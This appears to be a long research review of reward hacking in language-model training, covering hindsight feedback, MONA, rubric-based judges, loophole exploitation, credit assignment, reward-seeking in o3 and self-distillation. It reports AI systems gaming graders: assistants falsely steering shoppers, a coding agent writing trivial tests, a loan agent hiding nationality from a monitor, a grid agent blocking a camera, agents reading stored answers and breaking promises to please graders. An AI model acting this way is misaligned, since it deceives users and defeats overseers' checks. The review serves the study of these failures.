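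The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with prewritten answers from two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. Right after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the first group but barely changed in the second, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their item, was 64% in the first group and 23% in the second. These differences are large, but they come from ten shopping scenarios and one trained model per method. In a separate check, the simulated judge's choice of store matched that of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios.

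Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time. Training on immediate ratings lowered this to 50%, while hindsight training raised it slightly, to 58%. On TrustLLM, a broader set of tests, hindsight training raised average accuracy on questions about made-up information from 44% to 50%. Sycophancy hardly changed. The model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences 68.5% of the time before hindsight training and 66.7% after.

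Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that immediate ratings can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) flagged real conversations with a language model that risked disempowering the user, and found that they had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants. Most of those who could choose among response styles preferred sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks, people who used such AI became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. A judge who waited only until the end of the day would miss a decline like this, and a simulator would show it only if the effect were already built in.

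### When the judge sees only part of the outcome

In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A and falsely called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Partial hindsight would reveal that A had adjustable racks, but not that the customer could have paid $180 less for B. Liang and colleagues also tested an "oracle" version that showed the judge all the outcome information. This brought ratings and utility closer together, but a real judge seldom knows how every rejected option would have turned out.

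Hindsight can also distort a judge's sense of what was foreseeable. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) summarizes decades of research showing that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was beforehand, and cites work suggesting that language models make similar errors. This bias does little harm if the judge only reports how well things went, because luck averages out over many cases. But a judge who decides whether the advice was reasonable may punish sensible advice that turned out badly and reward reckless advice that turned out well.

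### Rewarding each step by itself

Farquhar and colleagues take the opposite side. Their worry is an agent that takes several steps, where an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. They define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed together to get the high return. Their remedy is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent picks the action that maximizes

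reward now + expected later rewards.

Under MONA it maximizes

reward now + approval now,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Later rewards train only later actions. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from discovering what pays off.

In the earlier planning example, suppose the overseer expects a check to follow a plan. It would then value "plan" at 2 and "quick" at 1, and these targets for the first step would no longer depend on the learner's later behavior. The learner starts to plan at once, even if it checks only three of its ten plans, so it gets many chances to learn that checking scores better than skipping.

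Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove what MONA changes. In the diagram, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action through that quantity to a reward that counts toward its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count when the agent chooses the current action. No path through a later state leads to either of them, so the agent has no incentive to set up a later hack.

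The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is promising, as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants did. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot fix sycophancy or any other hack that takes only one step. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will never carry out a multi-step hack, since the agent could stumble on one or have learned the habit before this training began.

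### Code, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. The researchers prompted the model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to act like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

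In the loan task, a model first summarized a fictional application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from that summary alone. The researchers had deliberately biased the "correct" answers so that nationality predicted them perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted them only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this limit and the ordinary agent exceeded it, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either agent's summaries. When the researchers switched the nationality on each application without changing anything else, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent had been using its summaries to pass nationality to the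 decision step in a way the monitor didn't detect.

The monitor probably didn't teach the agent to avoid mentioning nationality openly. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still didn't mention it openly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

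In the third task, an agent on a small grid pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one box. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect two rewards. With PPO, ordinary training led to blocking in 91.5% of attempts and to the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts. MONA also trained an agent that had been blocking the camera in every attempt to stop, so it can remove the hack as well as keep learners from discovering it.

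These last figures depend on an overseer with perfect foresight, whose approval the researchers calculated from a policy that already performed the intended behavior. When they added noise, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to do the task reliably, and the hack eventually returned as it looked further ahead. Approval in the two language-model tasks was much cruder, covering only whether the tests were correct or whether the summary mentioned nationality, but MONA still prevented the hacks.

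### A frozen copy finishes the task

Forecasting how useful a step will be is hard, but a designer can instead have a model finish the task and score the step by the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan summaries. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still myopic, since it learned to write summaries only from this approval. Even so, the multi-step hack returned, and nationality again affected the decision through the agent's summaries.

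Freezing the model keeps A(x), the average reward when it makes a decision from summary x, the same throughout training. The target for the first step therefore no longer depends on how the learner will handle the second. The learner cannot coordinate with its future self, but it can still adapt its summaries to the frozen model's fixed reactions. Suppose neutral summaries lead the frozen model to the "correct" answer 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, and summaries that carry nationality raise this to 85%, for an average of 0.7. Because the target is stable, training will consistently favor the summaries that carry nationality, even though nobody wanted them.

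Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert policy if the approval for each action is the return the expert would go on to get. This follows from the policy improvement theorem. But the guarantee is about measured reward, so if part of that reward comes from a hack, the same proof applies to learning the hack.

Another of their tests helps explain why freezing had so little effect. They gave summaries from an agent in ordinary training to an untrained model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the agent had only a small advantage over the untrained model, so its hack worked even on a reader that had not adapted to it. The advantage grew later, as the agent's two steps adapted to each other. Freezing the reader prevents only hacks that depend on this mutual adaptation.

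Freezing can also preserve a weakness. In the planning example, a frozen copy that checks three plans in ten would always make planning worth 0.6. A learner that chose its first step by this score would never plan, even if it could have become much better at checking.

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as an attempt to fix sycophancy, a single-step hack, and cite their frozen-model test as a concrete case where hindsight feedback failed. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it would be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as better tools for human overseers.

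The two experiments are comparable in that a model reads what the learner wrote and makes a decision, and the outcome determines the score. But their measures differ in quality. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase by whether it met the customer's need, which is close to what the designers wanted. The loan task scored decisions against answers that the researchers had biased on purpose. The frozen-model test therefore shows that scoring by outcomes is dangerous when the measure rewards something the designers don't want, but not that hindsight is harmful when the measure is sound.

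Forecasts can have the same fault. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how much reward a loan summary will lead to. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the hack without understanding it. By the law of total expectation, an accurate forecast of a flawed measure is, on average, as flawed as the measure. MONA is safer only when the overseer approves a step because they can see why it would help, rather than because they predict it will score well.

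### What the overseer knows when scoring

The timing of a score can affect the learner's choice even if nobody corrupts anything. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximize the score it gets from an overseer. He considers two versions of Newcomb's problem, both with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In one, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has won, while in the other, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took.

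Two theories of rational choice give different answers to this problem. In evidential decision theory, the value of a choice is the amount of money the agent can expect *given* that it makes that choice. Taking one box is good evidence that the predictor filled it, so the expected amount is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both gives 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. In causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice count. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

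If the overseer sees the money, the score is the amount won, so the overseer's decision theory has no effect. The agent's decision theory determines its choice, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both. If the overseer sees only the action, it has to estimate the score using its own decision theory. An evidential overseer gives a higher score for taking one box, while a causal overseer gives a higher score for taking both. Either kind of agent then takes whichever action earns the higher score.

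Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave such judgments to the overseer must have it assign rewards before it observes anything new about the world. If outcomes determine the score, the agent's own reasoning shapes its behavior instead of the overseer's. He notes that assigning rewards this early makes them less accurate and may slow learning. His analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, and it assumes the overseer knows everything the agent knows, which would not be true of humans overseeing a highly capable system. His advice is much the same as that of Farquhar and colleagues, though he reaches it by a different argument.

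### Replacing the perfect overseer

A perfect overseer for the camera task would not exist in practice, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried training an overseer instead. He first confirmed the original contrast using data released by Farquhar and colleagues, without repeating their full training runs. He then trained two simple classifiers on recorded attempts, one to predict the probability of the intended behavior and the other to predict the probability of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

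In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the hack back.

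The second classifier also had to learn from examples of hacking. MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't need them, because it should work even if the overseer can't recognize a hack. Heath didn't test approval based on letting a model finish the task, so the loan experiment remains the main evidence on that kind of approval.

### Choosing between them

Hindsight feedback guards against a learner misleading its judge about the future. It suits an assistant that affects the result only through its advice, provided that someone can observe or simulate the result for long enough and measure the right thing. MONA guards against a learner tampering with its own evaluation, as an agent that writes its own tests could. It needs an overseer who can judge the value of each step in advance, and it doesn't protect that overseer from persuasion.

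MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder until the game was over, so an overseer would not have approved it. The surprise was welcome because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and an overseer may be unable to tell which. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still catch most hacks by monitoring.

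The two sets of experiments can't settle the dispute because they differ in too many ways. Liang and colleagues changed what the judge knew, in tasks where the assistant couldn't alter the outcome record. Farquhar and colleagues mostly changed how far back rewards were credited to earlier steps, in tasks where the agent could exploit a faulty measure. A direct test would use one task with both weaknesses. For example, a shopping assistant could write the checklist for grading a purchase and then advise the customer. Researchers would train it with a judge who forecasts the outcome and with one who sees the graded outcome, each with and without crediting later rewards to the checklist step. They would then compare all four versions by a true utility that neither judge sees.

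Researchers could then vary how much the assistant's checklist counts toward the final grade. If it counts for nothing, the judge who sees outcomes should do better, as in the shopping experiments. If it counts for everything, the assistant can write a checklist that any purchase would pass, and the forecasting judge should do better, provided that judge can recognize a useless checklist. The useful result would be how much the checklist has to count before the forecasting judge does better. Every version of the assistant would need enough training to become competent, since Heath's agent avoided the hack without learning the task.

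## Experiments with judges that read the whole transcript

When no rule can check whether an attempt succeeded, developers often have a language model judge it. The judge reads the finished transcript along with a rubric, a written list of what a good attempt should contain, and returns a single score. The training method then has to turn that score into a signal for every step.

### One score for many steps

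A common way to do this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The learner makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt i receives the number

A_i = (R_i − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training then raises or lowers the probability of everything the learner wrote in attempt i, in proportion to A_i. Suppose a judge accepts one of eight attempts, scoring it 1 and the others 0. A_i is about +2.5 for the accepted attempt and about −0.35 for each of the others. If the judge accepts six of the eight, A_i is only +0.54 for each accepted attempt. An accepted attempt therefore changes the learner much more when acceptances are rare, even if the judge accepted it by mistake.

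*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing may take 50 to 200 steps before receiving any reward, and that single reward has to train every step. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the training signal gets noisier as attempts get longer. The average reward across a group of attempts is a sensible baseline at the start of a task but not later on. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time overall, but 80% of the time once it has made a good search. Any action it takes after such a search will look about 0.5 better than average. This favors no particular next action in the long run, but in a finite batch it adds noise that can hide the difference between a good next step and a poor one.

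### A frozen judge and its biases

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats a judge's score as true reward plus bias and noise. If the noise averages zero, the objective under a frozen judge is

J(π) = average true reward + average bias.

This objective is fixed, so training can settle, but it pushes toward the highest sum. A habit that earns an undeserved bonus of 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.3 is worth a net 0.2, so training favors it, and more attempts only make that estimate more precise. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts, but not which attempts at a task score higher.)

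The true reward is normally hidden, so the researchers added a known bias to the reward. Qwen3.5-27B acted as the judge and scored each answer against the rubric. In a separate role, the same model checked each answer for a particular feature and added 0.5 if the feature was present. The learner, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the sum, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately. They tested four features on two sets of tasks. Each task called for a single answer, so the judge read everything it scored, but there were no intermediate steps to read.

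To date the point where score and quality parted, the researchers looked for the first step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Six of the eight runs reached such a point:

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step where score and quality parted | Detector's estimate |
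|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each set of tasks, features with higher ratios took over sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers they appeared in. In the two remaining runs, the learner never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in those tasks for the learner to find it in time, so longer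 training might have changed the result.

The damage could outweigh the gains from training. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with it. The study's "clean" score also came from a language model, so any bias the judge already had would still affect that score undetected.

A second part of the study tested whether an observer could tell from the training logs alone when reward hacking began. The researchers gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but no information about the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed and then narrowed down when the change began. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, and most of the total error came from the fixed-format run. Simpler monitors that examined one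 step at a time missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained reward hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports results from four test environments, where a model's normal performance score sometimes held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common. Watching that score alone would therefore not reliably reveal the shortcut.

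### Which weakness training finds first

A real judge has many weaknesses, and most of them may never matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a learner would exploit first. Their learner, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered math problems, and a judge compared each answer with a reference solution. They studied 14 types of empty or irrelevant answer that some judges accept as correct. For each type, they calculated its exposure before training:

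exposure = answers per training step × how often the learner produces the type × how often the judge accepts it.

If a type of answer makes up 2% of the 256 answers in each step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3, meaning that it receives about three undeserved rewards per step.

Only 19 of the untrained learner's roughly 175,000 responses belonged to any of the 14 types, and in control runs it did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on data that contained these types of answers in known proportions, then trained it against seven different judges. It exploited a weakness in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from a fine-tuned model. In all 12, the first type it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the first type in six of these runs, and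 how often the learner produced each type would have done so in two.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the learner would exploit it. On hard problems, the learner exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but a related judge with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept some of the bad answers that the learner produced. An overall agreement rate, like the 88% between Weblica's judge and human evaluators, is therefore little help in predicting which of a judge's errors the learner will find during training.

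The learner exploited judges only on hard problems. On these problems, an accepted bad answer was often the only accepted answer in its group, so it got the large advantage that GRPO gives to rare successes.

Training didn't always end on the first weakness the learner exploited. In several runs, a different type of answer later overtook the first, and in each case the judge accepted the new type more often. A fixed objective should produce this pattern. Early on, the learner picks up whatever earns rewards most often, but once one type fills most of each group, only a type with a higher acceptance rate can still beat the average. So a learner that appears to have settled may still move to a weakness that is rewarded more often.

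### Higher scores without better work

None of this requires changing a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running agents, mostly for reviewing contracts, that improved by having their instructions rewritten. A language model proposed the changes, and the system kept a change if the agent's measured pass rate did not fall.

One judge that graded an agent's explanations gave too much weight to certain vocabulary, and the optimizer rewrote the instructions so that every explanation used it. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. In a test of contract analysis, agents passed all 47 cases because they could read stored copies of the expected answers. Without that access, the pass rate was 68.1%. Wahi noticed the problem because the agents had passed a case with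 a faulty reference answer that no honest agent would have given. Wahi now adds such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score prompts an investigation.

Errors in the labels also did lasting harm. A software fault had marked some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In a one-off evaluation, the fault would only have made the score wrong, but here it made the agent worse at its job because the loop optimized that score.

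Wahi also tried to repair a judge of code quality. Four rounds of changes to its rubric left exact agreement with the reference scores between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. But a language model had produced 39 of the 54 sets of reference scores, so these figures largely measure agreement with another model.

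All the figures come from single runs on small test sets. The best evidence of a real improvement is a gain of two cases out of 19 held-out cases (10.5 percentage points). Wahi's examples show convincingly that these failures occur, but they don't show how often.

### Retraining the judge on current transcripts

One response is to keep retraining the judge on the learner's latest transcripts, with new labels. The tasks may change as well. WebRL, a 2024 system for training web agents, uses a learned model to judge whether an attempt succeeded and generates new tasks from failed attempts. The objective then shifts with the learner even if the judge stays the same, because the learner's failures determine what it practices next.

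There is little direct evidence on whether a learner and a retrained judge settle together. The four-round experiments with retrained reward models are encouraging but short. Work by Lyu and colleagues suggests that a single correction may not stop the learner from exploiting the judge. In four runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one type of bad answer, as if a developer had patched the judge. The learner exploited another type instead in every run, and predictions of which type, made before training, were correct in three of the four.

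Repeated patches could still work if each one lasts. But a judge retrained only on recent transcripts may lose earlier patches. Once the learner abandons a shortcut, new transcripts contain no examples of it, so nothing in the judge's training data keeps the judge rejecting it. The learner could then return to the shortcut, and the learner and judge could go back and forth, much like the short-memory forecaster in the threshold example. Keeping old transcripts should prevent this. They remain valid training data because whether a transcript fulfilled its task doesn't depend on what the learner does now.

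Retraining on too few labels is another risk. After Wahi tuned the code-quality judge on 15 software directories, it agreed with 80% of the scores on those directories but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

### Dividing the outcome among turns

Even an accurate score for the whole transcript gives the learner little information about which steps mattered. Several methods therefore use the finished transcript to divide credit among its steps. The experiments below all took their rewards from the task environment rather than from a language-model judge, so they test the division of credit separately from any bias in a judge's scores.

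Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from an exact formula. Let h_k(a | s, r) be the probability that the learner took action a in state s, given that it received reward r exactly k steps later. Then

Q(s, a) = average, over attempts from s, of the sum over k of δ^k × r × h_k(a | s, r) / π(a | s),

where δ is the discount factor. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the learner takes an action 20% of the time, 30% of all attempts earn a reward of 1, and the learner took the action in 60% of those successful attempts. The action is then worth 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.9. The method can also assess actions the learner didn't take in a given attempt.

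An earlier method, COCOA, applied this weighting only to later rewards and left immediate rewards unweighted. Ramesh and colleagues also weighted immediate rewards, which removes much of their noise. In a two-action problem where h was known exactly, the variance of the training signal fell from 5.99 to 0.11.

In practice, the learner has to train a separate model to estimate h. Because h changes with the policy, old attempts give wrong estimates, so researchers usually train the model only on the latest attempts. Old transcripts are still useful for training a transcript-level judge, but mostly not for training a model of the learner's own past choices.

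The gains depended on the task. In a test where only the first of 50 actions mattered and random rewards followed almost every step, the new method learned faster than every alternative, even with an estimated h. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task where useful feedback comes quickly, it did far worse than a standard method that learns to predict future reward. None of the tests involved language models.

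Language adds a difficulty, because a learner rarely writes exactly the same sentence twice, so counting how often an action precedes success is hopeless. Jiang and colleagues convert each turn, together with its context, into a list of numbers, so that turns with similar meanings lie close together. They then look for a scoring function v that makes

average of v over turns in successful attempts − average of v over all turns

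as large as possible, while never letting v change faster than the distance between turns. Turns with similar meanings therefore get similar scores. After rescaling v to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they combine it with the ordinary GRPO number:

credit for a turn = (A_i + ω × v) / (1 + ω),

where ω sets the weight of the turn's own score.

The online version takes its successful attempts from the current policy. The offline version uses a fixed collection of successes from the starting policy, so it can still distinguish good turns from bad when the learner fails every attempt at a task. The offline version assumes that what led to success at the start of training still leads to success later. Across seven question-answering tests, averaged over three runs, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 34.7% with GRPO, 37.5% with the online version and 39.2% with the offline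 one. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 39.5%, 44.1% and 43.9%. In these tests, the older successes helped the smaller model and did no harm to the larger one. A longer run that changed the learner's strategy more thoroughly would be a harder test of the offline version's assumption.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, avoid training any extra model. After an attempt ends, they show the learner's own model the final observation and recompute the probability of each action it took. For each action,

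u = typical probability per token with the outcome shown / typical probability per token without it.

An action that becomes more plausible once the outcome is known has a u above 1. The action's return is then

(u / average u in the attempt) × δ^(steps remaining) × R,

where R is the final reward and the first factor has upper and lower limits. The method compares this return with those of other actions taken from the same observed state, and adds the result to the GRPO number. It also drops any negative result from the comparison if the attempt succeeded.

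The probabilities come from the policy that produced the attempts, so they are as current as the data, but they change as that policy learns. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the average score with the outcome shown rose from 0.24 in the first ten steps of a 200-step run to 0.79 in the last ten. Credit for the same transcript could therefore be divided differently later in training. Chakrabarti and Indurthi call u a measure of relevance rather than of cause, since a model's reaction to an outcome in its prompt only approximates the true h. The formula can't identify the good steps in a failed attempt, because every return is zero when R is zero.

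With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE succeeded in 96.4% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 77.9% for GRPO. On WebShop, RELACE reached 79.4% and GRPO 71.4%. The figures for competing methods come from other papers, and RELACE led the strongest of them on WebShop by 0.8 points, well within the variation between runs. An ablation gives better evidence that the ratio matters. Weighting actions only by their probability with the outcome shown, without dividing by the original probability, lowered the WebShop result to 75.8%.

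Assigning credit more precisely would not correct a judge's bias. If a judge's approval depended on one persuasive sentence near the end, that sentence would be much more common in approved attempts than in others, and all of these methods would tend to give it extra credit.

### Learning to aim at the judge

So far, the learner has only needed to pick up habits that happen to score well. It might instead learn to work out what the judge rewards and do that. The objective J(π) doesn't distinguish the two while the judge rewards the intended behavior, because it depends only on the transcripts the policy produces in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an older example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right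 instead of looking for the coin.

In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on made-up documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy would keep the promise more often than the second if the model cared only about its developers' wishes, and less often if it was a reward-seeker.

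They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before reading any documents, so its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more often on average as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests similarly raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

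This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about a grader. But it comes mainly from one training run, and it doesn't show that language-model judges cause the effect more than automatic checks do. A model might also guess that it is being tested, although the beliefs were taught through documents rather than in the prompt to reduce that risk.

Why such a tendency would spread can be seen from the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced to describe natural selection and which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. Let s(τ) measure some trait of a transcript, and let w(τ) be the transcript's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The average of w under the old policy is 1, so the average of the trait changes by

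average of w × s − average of s = covariance of w and s.

If 10% of transcripts contain reasoning about the grader and an update makes those transcripts 20% more likely on average, the share rises to 12%. A reward can make a trait more common without targeting it if the trait tends to appear in transcripts that score well, as the particular words and blessing phrases did in the rubric study.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to let developers address the cause of an unwanted trait.

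Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. Guessing what the grader wants can increase reward on every kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind is reinforced only on that kind. The post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still dominate after training if variety is added. Developers often add variety to stop a model from relying on a shortcut that works in only one setting. If the toy model's result holds for large models, the same measure could encourage them to aim for whatever the judge rewards.

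## Experiments with learners taught by a copy that has seen the outcome

RELACE uses a model's reaction to the final outcome to divide a reward among its actions. Self-distillation with hindsight trains the model directly on that reaction, so the training signal need not include the reward. Hübotter and colleagues described the method in January 2026. By August, Robert and Qader (2026) had counted more than two hundred works on it and closely related methods in their critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*.

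The self-teacher is the learner's own model with feedback f, such as an error message, added to its prompt. Let s_t be the question plus the learner's answer up to token t. The loss is

L = sum over t of KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t, f)).

Each term measures how far the learner's predictions for the next token are from the self-teacher's. Training treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed numbers. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore feedback. The gradient has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient in which each possible next token a gets the credit

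log(π(a | s_t, f) / π(a | s_t)).

Training raises a token's probability if the feedback makes the self-teacher more likely to predict it, and lowers it if the feedback makes the self-teacher less likely to. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but an error message can still change the self-teacher's predictions.

### Results on code and science questions

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 recent programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final result with a quarter as many answers.

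On science questions and tool use, the environment's only feedback was whether an answer was right, so the researchers showed the self-teacher a successful attempt from the same group. Across five tasks and two models, accuracy after five hours of training averaged about 70%, compared with 67% for GRPO, and answers were on average less than a third as long.

The method depends on how well the model can use feedback. It did little better than GRPO with small Qwen3 models, and worse with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

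### When the teacher conditions correctly

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, one of which succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. Let p be its probability of choosing the better one. By Bayes' rule, a self-teacher that conditions correctly on success predicts the better action with probability

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.4(1 − p)).

Suppose a learner chooses equally often between two options, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. A copy of the learner that has seen the attempt succeed gives the better option a probability of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. If the learner matches that prediction and then serves as the next teacher, the next two rounds give 0.8 and 0.889. Each round doubles the odds of the better option, so its probability passes 0.999 after ten rounds. The success rate rises from 60% to 66.7%, 72% and 75.6% over the first three rounds, and approaches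 80%.

Correct conditioning never makes the learner worse. Let Q be the success rate of each action and V the learner's overall success rate. Each round raises V by

variance of Q / V,

where the variance is taken over the learner's own choices. At 50/50 the variance is 0.04, so the gain is 0.04/0.6, or 6.7 percentage points. Imitating only successful attempts would have the same effect on average.

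The self-teacher has to condition on success even when the attempt failed. If it conditioned on the actual outcome, it would give the better action a probability of 0.667 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. These average 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is the learner's own probability, so there would be almost nothing to learn. The prompt that Hübotter and colleagues used avoids this problem by following the feedback with an instruction to solve the original question correctly.

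### Why training can settle on bad behavior

The loss is zero whenever the self-teacher's predictions equal the learner's. A model that ignores feedback therefore has zero loss, however well or badly it performs. For example, a model whose predictions stay at 50/50 after any feedback will keep succeeding 60% of the time. Such a model is stable in the same sense as a forecaster that doesn't change when retrained.

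Correct conditioning doesn't remove every bad resting point. A learner that never takes the better action will never start taking it, because the formula returns 0 when p is 0. If the learner takes that action even 1% of the time, it will prefer that action after seven rounds.

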